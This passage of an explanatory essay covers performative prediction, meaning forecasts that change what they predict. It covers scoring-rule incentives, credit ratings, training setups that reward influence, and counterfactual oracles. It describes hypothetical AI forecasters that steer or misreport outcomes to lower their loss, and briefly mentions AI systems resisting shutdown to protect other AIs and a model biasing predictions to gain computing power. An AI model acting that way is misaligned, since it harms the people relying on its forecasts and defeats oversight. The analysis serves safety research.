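Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems above 1 in which losses keep growing for a time under any retraining rule, if each model learns only from its own local information. Other systems above 1 may still settle, because the matrix records the size of each influence but not its direction, and opposite influences can cancel out. These results are mathematical, and to apply them to real lenders, a regulator would have to estimate how each bank's model affects every other bank's.

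### What the records can and cannot reveal

A developer who keeps every version of a model can sometimes estimate the model's influence by comparing successive versions. Hardt shows that three are enough if conditions stay the same. For the firm, the forecasts were 0.3, 0.34 and 0.372. The second change divided by the first is 0.032/0.04, or 0.8, which is the feedback coefficient. The fixed part is 0.34 − 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.1, and the stable point is 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. The developer could calculate this after two retrainings, long before the forecasts came close to 0.5.

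But Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback once conditions drift. If a recession adds 0.02 to the firm's risk before the second retraining, the third forecast is 0.392 and the estimated coefficient becomes 0.052/0.04, or 1.3. The developer would wrongly expect runaway feedback.

Differences between individual cases can help, but only if the records include the forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proposes training a second model that takes the original forecast as one of its inputs. This generally fails because the other inputs fully determine the forecast, but it can work if the forecasts are partly random or come in steps, such as whole grades. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) deals with hospital models that keep changing. It calculates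 the score each patient would have received under earlier versions and cut-offs, so researchers can use patients from different periods to estimate the effect of treatment.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a randomised trial of an earlier model to calculate limits on the effect of its successor, without a new trial after every update. It assumes that, all else being equal, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Self-fulfilling forecasts can break this assumption. In the hypothetical radiotherapy hospital, a patient correctly predicted to die soon loses a treatment they would have received if the model had wrongly predicted longer survival. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals for estimates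 made while predictions are changing the data. These intervals measure uncertainty from limited samples, not uncertainty about what would have happened without a forecast.

Records from after deployment cannot settle that by themselves. At the stable point, every firm has received the same forecast of 0.5, so the records don't show how the risk would respond to a different one. Earlier versions of the model gave different forecasts, and from those the developer can recover the whole line 0.1 + 0.8p. But that line doesn't give the baseline risk, which is the risk when no forecast is published. The 0.1 is the risk after a published forecast of 0, which reassures the lenders, and publishing no forecast may not reassure them at all.

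Suppose that, without a forecast, the lenders would withdraw with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The baseline risk would then be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In all three cases the lenders react the same way to a forecast, so the records after deployment are identical, however many firms they cover. Yet a forecast of 0.5 raises the risk by 20 percentage points in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it by 20 points in the third. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs outcomes that no forecast influenced. These can come from before deployment, if conditions have not changed since, or from firms for which the developer withholds the forecast.

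## Why rewarding accuracy can reward influence

Retraining moves the forecast for the firm in the worked example towards 0.5, because each new version corrects the error of the last. A person or AI system that understood how the lenders react, and wanted only the best expected score, would move the forecast away from 0.5. It would do this even if it had no opinion about whether the firm should survive.

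### Scoring the firm

When the forecaster publishes p, the firm fails with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. As in the weather example, the expected Brier loss is (p − q)² for the error plus q(1 − q) for the uncertainty. For the firm,

(p − q)² = (0.2p − 0.1)² = 0.01 − 0.04p + 0.04p², and

q(1 − q) = (0.1 + 0.8p)(0.9 − 0.8p) = 0.09 + 0.64p − 0.64p².

The sum is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², the firm's performative risk.

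| Published forecast | True risk afterwards | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.002 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The only honest forecast, 0.5, has the highest total loss. A forecaster can reduce the loss by matching the outcome or by making the outcome easier to predict. A weather forecaster can do only the first, because forecasts don't change the weather. Here, moving the forecast a distance d away from 0.5 adds 0.04d² to the loss from error and takes 0.64d² off the loss from uncertainty, so the incentive to make the outcome easier to predict is sixteen times as strong as the incentive to match it.

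Once a forecaster has announced its forecast, its score depends only on the outcome. If it gave a 0.9 probability that the firm would fail, it will lose 0.01 if the firm fails and 0.81 if the firm survives, so it is 0.8 better off if the firm fails. After announcing 0.1, it has an equally large stake in the firm's survival. Only a forecast of 0.5 leaves it with no stake. A proper scoring rule therefore gives nearly every forecaster a stake in the outcome, which is harmless when the forecaster cannot affect that outcome.

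The logarithmic rule has the same problem as the Brier loss. The forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 0 risks an infinite loss. The firm minimizes its expected loss by forecasting about 0.04 or 0.96, which produce true risks of about 0.13 and 0.87, respectively. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers use the same formula to train large language models to predict text.

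### How far the best forecast strays from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues studied "oracle AI", a proposed type of system that might be safer because it only makes forecasts. They proved that a score-maximising oracle would generally publish forecasts that differed from its own probability estimates.

Their first result covers every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which honesty is the single best policy when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule, and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which that is the only fixed point and some other forecast scores better. The proof starts with people so credulous that every forecast comes exactly true. All forecasts are then honest, and the forecaster picks one that makes the outcome easier to predict. If people are slightly less credulous, the outcome falls a little short of the chosen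 forecast. When that error is small enough, the forecast still scores better than the fixed point.

Such cases are not rare. If the curve that links forecasts to risks is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability is zero that the best forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. With Brier loss, a best forecast in that range must satisfy

p − q = s(p − 0.5),

where s is the slope of the curve, or how much the risk changes for a small change in the forecast. The left side is the error. It is zero only if the slope is zero or the forecast is exactly one half, and either would be a coincidence. The worked firm happens to have its fixed point at one half, but there the two pressures balance at the highest loss instead of the lowest.

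The same equation limits the error. Since p is never more than 0.5 away from one half, the error is at most half the steepest slope. A forecaster with little influence therefore can't gain by being very wrong, but it can still mislead people. For example, if a firm's risk of failure is 0.125 + 0.25p, the honest forecast is one sixth, with a loss of 0.139. The lowest loss, 0.125, comes from a forecast of 0. A forecaster that minimizes its loss would therefore report no risk of failure, even though one in eight such firms would fail.

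In simulations with straight-line reactions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors can reach this limit for slopes up to 0.5. With more influence, the largest errors shrink, because the outcome follows the forecast more closely and the forecast cannot go below 0 or above 1. For the firm in the worked example, the limit is 0.4, but the best forecasts are wrong by only 0.1. A small error is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster has little influence. The researchers also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with randomly generated reactions. The best forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point. These figures come from artificial cases and are not estimates of how wrong a real system would be.

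Their hypothetical bank run shows how a small error can accompany a large effect. The newspaper could honestly print a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of a run, and either forecast would have a Brier loss of 0.09. If it printed 100 per cent instead, the chance of a run would be 94.6 per cent by their formula, and the loss would fall to 0.054. The best reassuring forecast, about 3 per cent, has a loss of 0.078. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore print 100 per cent.

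These results assume that the forecaster knows how people will react and takes that into account. Ordinary retraining does not do this, nor does a prediction market of small traders. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a market ends up close to a fixed point, since no single trader can move the outcome much. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a company that takes its influence into account can always do at least as well as one that doesn't. Whether AI systems learn to take their influence into account in practice is an empirical question.

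### Punishing an expert who misreports

If accuracy rewards dishonest forecasts, an obvious response is to check the forecaster's work and punish misreporting. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an expert who faces this threat. An event has a true chance t before the expert speaks. Announcing p moves the chance to

αp + (1 − α)t,

where α is the expert's influence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control. The worked firm's line has this form, with α = 0.8 and t = 0.5. The match is not perfect, because in Chan's model announcing t leaves the chance as it was, whereas the firm's baseline risk is 0.3 and a forecast of 0.5 raises it.

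The expert expects to pay a penalty of (k/2)(p − t)², so large lies cost much more than small ones. Here k combines the chance of being caught with the size of the fine. With Brier loss and a large enough k, the expert's best announcement is

p = t + α(2t − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if the formula goes outside that range. Take an expert with an influence of 0.5 who knows that the chance is 0.3. If k is 2, she announces 0.20, which lowers the chance to 0.25. If k is 10, she announces 0.28 and lowers it to 0.29.

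Chan proves that no finite penalty makes the expert announce exactly 0.3, whichever strictly proper rule the user chooses. For small lies, the gain is proportional to the size of the lie, but the penalty is proportional to its square. Halving the lie halves the gain but quarters the penalty, so the gain from a small enough lie always exceeds the penalty. The exception is an event whose true chance is one half, because the expert then has no stake to exploit. For the firm in the worked example, the best forecast is 0.5 when k is above 1.2, and 0 or 1 when k is below it.

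Rewarding accuracy can also lead an expert to understate her confidence rather than exaggerate it. Chan considers events that become less predictable when the expert sounds confident. If a forecaster declares an election nearly won, for example, the leading candidate's supporters may stay at home. In Chan's version, a forecast at either extreme moves the chance all the way to one half, and a forecast of one half leaves it alone. Suppose the favourite would win with probability 0.8. With no penalty, the expert's best announcement is about 0.68, partly because understating her confidence keeps the race more predictable. The favourite's chance is then about 0.76.

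Chan proposes that we stop rewarding accuracy. An expert who receives a fixed salary and is penalised for misreporting gains nothing from influencing the outcome and does best by telling the truth. But the user must be able to recognise a misreport without already knowing the true probability, and Chan doubts that anyone knows how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Boeken and colleagues and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead suggest continuing to score accuracy but asking for separate forecasts for each action people might take.

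### Choosing between two honest forecasts

A penalty for misreporting is no help if the harmful forecast is honest. Suppose every lender withdraws from the firm when the forecast exceeds 0.5, and no lender withdraws otherwise. The firm fails with probability 0.98 if the lenders withdraw and 0.1 if they stay. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.98 are then both exactly right. Their losses are

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and

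0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

A forecast of 0.98 has the lowest loss, 0.0196, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy publishes it. Out of a hundred such firms, 98 fail instead of 10.

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy does best at the fixed point further from one half. If firms failed only 80 per cent of the time after a withdrawal, the loss from the pessimistic forecast would be 0.16, and the forecaster would publish 0.1. The incentive can therefore protect a firm when survival is easier to predict than failure. This may be less common for firms that depend on short-term loans, because they will almost certainly fail without cash but could still fail with it if they lose their customers.

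Credit rating agencies face a version of this choice. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a firm whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. Such terms were common. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5 per cent of firms reported contracts with explicit rating triggers. In the model, higher payments lead the firm's owners to default sooner. An agency that wants its ratings to match the true chance of default must then rate the firm even lower.

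More than one set of ratings can therefore be accurate. If a "soft" agency gives high grades, interest rates stay low and few firms default, so its grades are accurate. If a "tough" agency gives low grades, interest rates rise and more firms default, so its grades are accurate too. In Manso's main numerical example, bankruptcy destroys about 10 per cent of the firm's asset value under the tough policy and almost nothing under the soft one.

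Manso's agency only has to put each firm in the right grade, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer either policy. A Brier score would favor the tough policy in some of Manso's cases, because that policy causes immediate default, which the agency could predict perfectly for a loss of zero.

An agency may also choose the tough policy out of caution. After Enron's collapse, Moody's announced that it would test whether firms could survive if their rating triggers went off. Manso points out that a firm can fail this test and still be safe as long as nobody downgrades it, so failing the test does not justify a downgrade. Standard & Poor's had taken almost the opposite view in a December 2001 report, writing, "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But ignoring the triggers also produces wrong ratings, because two otherwise equal firms with different triggers will default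 at different times. In 2004 Standard & Poor's republished the report with a correction, accepting that ratings could reflect the danger from triggers.

Competition between rating agencies does not reliably help. If a loan's interest rate depends on the lower of two ratings, either agency can make the other's soft rating wrong by being tough, so only the tough policy survives. Only the soft policy survives if the rate depends on the higher rating. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

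### Paying the forecaster when the firm survives

Manso's preferred solution is for each firm to pay its agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives. The agency would still care mainly about accuracy, but among accurate policies it would choose the one with the fewest defaults.

For the firm with two honest forecasts, publishing 0.98 instead of 0.1 lowers the Brier loss by 0.0704 and reduces the firm's chance of survival by 0.88. If every 0.01 of Brier loss costs the agency $10,000 in lost reputation, the pessimistic forecast is worth an extra $70,400 to the agency. A fee of more than $80,000, paid only if the firm survives, would outweigh that gain, since 0.88 × $80,000 is $70,400.

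Holden, Natvik and Vigier (2014), in *An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating*, argue that a bias of this kind can backfire. In their model, each creditor has some private information and sees a good or bad rating before deciding whether to renew its loan. Creditors know what the agency gains from each rating. If the agency favours the firms it rates, creditors discount its good ratings and take its bad ones more seriously, because only very bad news would have overcome the bias. Ratings then increase defaults on average. If the agency has a known bias towards bad ratings, its ratings reduce defaults on average.

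The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how creditors react. Manso takes their reactions as given, which fits a contract that raises the interest rate automatically after a downgrade. Holden and colleagues assume that creditors interpret the rating, which fits a bank deciding whether to renew a loan. A going-concern opinion can do damage both by triggering automatic contract terms and by influencing creditors' decisions.

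The agency in their model has reason to use its influence even if it is unbiased. It earns 1 if it gives a good rating to a borrower that survives or a bad rating to one that defaults, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a firm has a 40 per cent chance of default, which a good rating would leave unchanged and a bad rating would raise to 65 per cent. A good rating would be right 60 per cent of the time and a bad one 65 per cent, so the agency gives the bad rating even though the firm would probably have survived without it.

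Whether a good or a bad rating has more influence depends on how badly creditors need cash. When cash is scarce, they are already reluctant to renew, so a good rating changes little and a bad one can be enough to make them withdraw. The agency then becomes harsher than an outside observer with the same information would be. When cash is plentiful, good ratings have more influence and the agency becomes more generous. Ratings therefore add to the risk of default when it is already high and reduce it when it is low. In both situations, the ratings predict outcomes better than the outside observer could if there were no agency, so the agency's influence improves its record of accuracy.

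Holden and colleagues cite research on one large agency that often adjusted its ratings upwards between 2003 and 2007, then became much stricter in April 2007 as a recession approached. That pattern fits their model, but it would also fit an agency that chased fees in the boom and then worried about its reputation. The model assumes that the agency's information is less precise than each creditor's. *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016), a later version about government debt, explains that an agency with precise enough information might coordinate investors completely and so more or less decide the outcome. An auditor who has seen a firm's private records may be closer to that case.

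### Warnings that prevent the harm

In the Book of Jonah, the prophet tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent, the city survives, and Jonah is angry. His forecast was self-defeating, like the Covid warning.

A Brier score penalises warnings that prevent the outcomes they predict. Suppose a dam has a 70 per cent chance of failing this winter if it is not repaired. If an engineer publishes a risk above 50 per cent, the authorities repair the dam and the chance drops to 2 per cent. Otherwise they do nothing.

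| Published forecast | Chance that the dam fails | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.482 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.260 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.250 |

The engineer gets the best score by publishing 0.50, which is just too low to trigger the repairs. Without repairs, about 70 out of a hundred such dams would fail, instead of 2 with them. An engineer who publishes the true risk of leaving the dam alone has nearly twice the expected loss of one who publishes 0.50.

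Reputation can have the same effect as a formal score. People who see an intact dam can't easily tell whether the engineer prevented a disaster or none was going to happen. If they conclude that she exaggerates, they may ignore her next warning, even though the first was useful. But a warning that causes the harm it predicts makes its author look perceptive. An audience that trusts forecasters according to their records will tend to trust damaging warnings too much and protective ones too little.

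The bias isn't inevitable. People sometimes value the precaution for its own sake. For example, a pupil may be grateful for a teacher's warning that made him study harder and pass the exam. A forecaster who gets credit for precautions might even warn too often. The engineer could also predict what will happen if nobody repairs the dam, but once someone repairs it, nobody can check whether she was right.

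### Why auditors have different incentives

Auditors care about fees and the risk of lawsuits, and nobody pays them by Brier score. But an auditor who cared only about avoiding errors would have much the same incentives as the forecasters above.

The earlier costs make this concrete. A missed failure costs the auditor $4 million, a false alarm costs $1.5 million, and a bankrupt client takes $3 million of future fees with it. Suppose that a warning would raise one firm's risk from 0.1 to 0.98, because its lenders would withdraw. At a second firm, a warning would reduce the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, because it would prompt early talks with the bank. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

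| Effect of the warning | Errors only: stay silent | Errors only: warn | Errors and fees: stay silent | Errors and fees: warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruins the firm | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 2.97 |
| Helps to save the firm | 1.20 | 1.35 | 2.10 | 1.65 |

An auditor who cares only about avoiding errors will warn about a firm that the warning will ruin, and stay silent about a firm that a warning could save. If the auditor also counts the fees lost when a client fails, it will stay silent about the first firm and warn about the second, because it now has a reason to care whether its clients survive. Manso proposes payments for rating agencies that would give them a similar reason.

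This argument supports giving a forecaster some stake in the outcome, but not trusting auditors' present incentives. The same fees can discourage a warning that lenders need, while liability encourages auditors to warn. By Holden and colleagues' reasoning, if lenders know that auditors warn partly to avoid lawsuits, each warning should alarm them less. But that applies only to lenders who interpret the opinion, since a warning can breach a loan covenant whether it is well founded or merely cautious.

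An AI system that developers train only to reduce its Brier loss does not risk losing fees or being sued. Developers could add a reward for the firm's survival, but that would not make the system honest. In the original worked example, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same loss, so even a tiny reward for survival would make 0 the best choice. The firm would be much safer than after a forecast of 1, but lenders would read that it could not fail, even though one in ten such firms does.

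## Whether trained models learn to steer outcomes

Under the scoring formula, the best-scoring forecast for the firm in the worked example is 0 or 1. A model trained with the formula may still never learn to give that forecast, because its training may never lead it to try it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this difference. An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve the model's performance. It is "revealed" if the training method would teach that behaviour more often than chance, given enough data and a large enough model, and "hidden" otherwise. A model "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. The proofs by Oesterheld and colleagues show that an incentive to influence outcomes is often present. Whether it is revealed depends on how developers train the model.

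### Three ways to train a forecaster

Many forecasting models learn from events that have already happened. A model cannot change those events, so this training rewards only accuracy. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter language model on prediction-market questions and related news headlines. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, restricts a larger model to information from before each event and improves its Brier score by 27 per cent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates its training questions from daily news.

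A developer may also keep retraining a model on outcomes that occur after people have read its forecasts. In the earlier worked example, this retraining moves the forecast for the firm from 0.3 towards 0.5. It does not reward the model for influencing outcomes, because each update treats the recorded outcomes as fixed.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model tries various answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the model publishes 0.2 for some firms and 0.4 for others. The average losses are 0.196 and 0.244, so training favours 0.2, although 0.4 is closer to the true risk that follows its publication. This can happen even if the developer is unaware of the lenders and the model has no information about them.

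| Training arrangement | Does it reward influence? | Forecast for the worked firm, starting at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed records from before any forecasts | No | Stays at 0.3 |
| Updates on outcomes after people read the forecasts | No, though the forecasts still have influence | Rises towards 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, with each published forecast scored on its own firms | Yes | Falls towards 0 |

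*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) applies reinforcement learning to questions whose answers are not yet known. Each evening, the system gives a model 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and reports a probability. A day later, the system looks up the answers and rewards a low Brier loss. Three small language models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training. They probably had no incentive to influence events, because they could only search, and the paper describes no step in which outsiders read the forecasts.

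Even if people had read the forecasts, this design might not have rewarded influence. The model makes four attempts at each question, and training compares them with one another. All four are scored against the same outcome, so making it easier to predict would help them equally. Suppose the lenders have read a forecast of 0.3, which gives the firm a 34 per cent risk of failure. Attempts of 0.2 and 0.4 would then have expected losses of 0.244 and 0.228, so training favours 0.4. It favoured 0.2 when each forecast had its own firms and readers. How developers group a model's attempts can therefore determine whether training rewards influence.

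Newer systems also learn what to do before they forecast. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a model with 35 billion parameters to gather its own evidence, and its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25 as its accuracy rose. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to search and to forecast the same event on several dates before the result is known. Searching the web changes little in the world, but if developers gave such a model tools for posting messages or placing bets, the same reward would apply to how it used them. And if people read its early forecasts, those forecasts could make the event easier to predict on later dates.

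### How influence could arise without a direct reward

Training strengthens whatever contributed to a better score. When a model is trained on fixed records of past events, its influence on events never contributes to its score, so training does not directly strengthen that influence. This is the main reason to expect that a model trained on past data will not steer outcomes.

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists ways in which models could come to steer outcomes anyway. One is selection among finished models. Suppose a company trains two models on the same records and tests each on a hundred new firms like the one in the worked example. By chance, one model publishes 0.2 and the other 0.4. The model that publishes 0.2 will have the lower average loss about 95 times out of 100, and the company will keep it, believing it has chosen the better forecaster. If the company keeps repeating the test with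 small variations on each winner, the forecasts will move towards 0. Customers who switch to whichever service has the best record could have the same effect.

A model may also learn a rule that is harmless on past data but harmful after deployment. It could learn to report its best estimate of the risk, or to report whichever forecast has the best expected score. These rules always give the same answer on past data, because the best estimate has the best expected score when the forecast has no influence. No amount of such data can therefore show which rule the model has learned. Once lenders start to read the forecasts, a model that follows the second rule and understands their reactions will report 0 or 1.

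The second rule seems harder to learn, since the model would have to represent how it is scored and compare possible answers. That is some reason to expect the model to learn the first. But a model that already searches through options when it plans or solves problems might do the same when it forecasts.

*Joint Scoring Rules* also tests what happens when training does reward influence. A small neural network forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the forecasts to choose one. The training calculation deliberately included the forecasts' effect on that choice. The network learned to push the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. It became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate about the eight actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The manipulation decreased when training no longer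 counted the forecasts' effect on the choice. This is good evidence that the training setup matters, but the environment was artificial and the experiment made influence easy to learn.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is a well-known statement of the worry. It concerns a machine whose designers want only accurate predictions. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (Sempere, 2020) lists some of the problems the story raises. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, they rise, and people vote according to its predictions. It may also push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

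The characters disagree about whether the machine would steer outcomes. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if published, so the machine must somehow choose among them. A mathematician replies that it only adjusts its answers to match past observations, whereas reinforcement learning would search for whatever earned the most reward. Such adjustments might never lead to a self-fulfilling prediction.

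An economist compares the machine's learning to a prediction market, where traders earn money by improving on the current forecast. This creates a different incentive from the one in the worked example. Suppose the market gives a firm a 0.3 chance of failure, and a trader who can decide the firm's fate is paid for reducing the Brier loss. Saving the firm and forecasting 0 cuts the loss from 0.09 to 0, while ruining it and forecasting 1 cuts the loss from 0.49 to 0. The trader therefore earns more than five times as much by causing the outcome the market thought less likely. If parts of a model competed for credit in this way, they could gain by making events less predictable to everyone else.

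Demski did not intend any character to be right about everything and was very uncertain about the answer. The story shows that "trained for accuracy" can describe several different learning processes, but it isn't evidence that any real system behaves like the Predict-O-Matic.

### Early experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built simple tests in which a learner can improve its results either in the intended way or by changing its future data. In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Such a prediction raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now but lowers the loss later.

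The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the training method to count only the current reward, so an agent that learns as intended should defect.

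With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often failed, although the researchers had not changed what counted as good performance. In the second test, learners that cooperate in the current round have usually cooperated in the previous one too, so they tend to have high current rewards. Selection can therefore copy them even though cooperating lowers their reward for that round.

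Failure also occurred without population-based training or any other selection between learners. In 10 of 30 runs, a standard method called Q-learning learned to cooperate most of the time. The researchers had to choose special starting conditions to get this result, and without those conditions the agent always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of the previous one's cooperation. This reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, although learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent.

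They then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the articles they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and altered readers' interests more. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60 per cent and less when it was below. Context swapping did not work in this simulation.

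These results show that selecting models by performance can favour models that influence their readers, even when each model's own training ignores that influence. They don't show how much real news services change their readers, because the researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation. The recommender had a single layer of 100 hidden units, and nothing in the experiment required it to understand its readers or to plan.

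### What language models have shown so far

No published work appears to show that a deployed forecaster has steered outcomes to improve its score. There also seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained or prompted a language model to forecast events it could affect, then measured whether it steered them to score better. The closest experiments address different questions.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had language models propose research ideas and predict how well each would work. It tested whether models were more optimistic about their own ideas and found almost no difference, at most 0.03 standard deviations. This is mildly reassuring about bias, but the study did not test whether a model would try to make its predictions come true.

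*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) had language models predict how much money they would send to a partner in a trust game, and then play it. A model could have made its forecast accurate by sending the amount it predicted, but the errors generally grew as the models predicted further ahead, from one round to six. The experiment measured whether the models' behaviour matched their predictions, but did not test whether a model would change its behaviour to earn a better score.

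A prediction can also influence people even when the system making it has learned nothing. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game in which they took either one box or two. An AI always predicted the same choice for a given player, and after each round the player saw whether it had been right. Players' choices moved towards the prediction, so the AI seemed to become more accurate although it never changed.

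A test for steering would therefore have to show more than that forecasts influence outcomes. Withholding some forecasts at random would reveal whether the rest change outcomes, but even a fixed prediction could do that. Extreme forecasts aren't enough evidence either, because a model may just be overconfident. Ye and colleagues show that a common reinforcement learning method can distort the probabilities a model reports when a question has more than two possible answers. Researchers could distinguish steering from overconfidence by training two copies of a model on simulated firms whose lenders read only the first copy's forecasts. If only the first copy shifted from honest forecasts towards ones that made outcomes more predictable, ordinary overconfidence would not explain the difference.

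Changing the reward would provide a stronger test. In the earlier example of the firm, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.98 are both honest, but 0.98 has the lower Brier loss. Researchers could subtract 0.1 from the loss whenever the firm survives, whatever the forecast was. A model that ignores its influence would have no reason to change its forecast, because it would treat the firm's survival as unaffected by what it predicts. But a model that accounts for its influence should switch to 0.1, which now has an expected loss of 0, compared with about 0.018 for 0.98. If models reliably switched, that would be good evidence that they were choosing outcomes to increase their reward.

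### Whether accurate predictors acquire goals

Some researchers expect very capable predictors to start pursuing goals. Predicting difficult events may require a model to plan what to investigate and compare possible strategies, and it could use the same abilities to choose between forecasts. A model that learns about the world may also learn about itself. It already has a process for making predictions, so reusing that process to work out what "the AI system" will publish may be simpler than learning to predict this separately. The model could then infer that its answer will affect the event it is predicting.

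*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) replies that a model can predict the effects of its own answers without choosing answers for their effects. The paper compares a good predictor to a scientific theory, which explains the world but has no goal of changing it. The argument depends on consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed predictions never feed back as reward. This rules out both rewarding influence directly and choosing between models by their results after deployment.

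They also argue that dangerous predictors are rare among possible ones. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player must find a hundred such moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor that manipulated people into giving it power would likewise need to make many well-coordinated errors, so training is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

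Go programs do learn to win, because their training rewards winning, and this weakens the comparison. The rarity of dangerous predictors is reassuring only if training does not favour them, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments show that selection can easily favour them without anyone noticing. Bengio accepts this condition, and warns in his talk that a model trained to reduce its errors after deployment would have an incentive to bias its predictions, for example to persuade engineers to give it more computing power. He adds that training must exclude both the influence the model actually has and the influence it only anticipates.

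Some harmful steering may not need many coordinated errors. In the worked example, moving every forecast further from one half is enough. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but their result covers only harms that a model could not cause by chance. A bias that makes lenders withdraw from struggling firms could fall outside that result and still bankrupt many of those firms.

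The argument also does not cover current language models. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that these models acquire implicit goals both from imitating human writing and from reinforcement learning. He gave the example of AI systems that disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. The forecasters in *FutureWorld* were ordinary language models that were then trained with reinforcement learning, so by his account they could have acquired goals from both sources.

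## Learning from forecasts that nobody acted on

A forecaster cannot gain by influencing an event if it is scored only when nobody reads the forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned this idea into a training method they called the counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assumed the system was intelligent enough to manipulate anyone who read its answers.

### How a counterfactual oracle works

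The oracle makes a forecast, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it. Usually the developers end the oracle's session with a reward of zero and only then read the forecast. In a small share of cases they never read it. An automated system stores the forecast, waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule. The reward is

I × S(forecast, outcome),

where S is the score, and I is 1 if the forecast stays hidden and 0 if people read it.

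Only hidden cases affect the reward, so the best forecast is the chance of the outcome when nobody reads the forecast. For the firm in the worked example, that is the baseline risk of 0.3. The expected Brier loss of a forecast p in a hidden case is (p − 0.3)² + 0.21, and the forecaster cannot reduce the 0.21 because the lenders never see p. Forecasts of 0 and 1, which scored best when lenders read everything, now score worse than 0.3. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the change with a causal diagram in which the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

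Publishing that forecast still raises the firm's risk to 0.34, so an honest oracle causes four extra failures per hundred firms.

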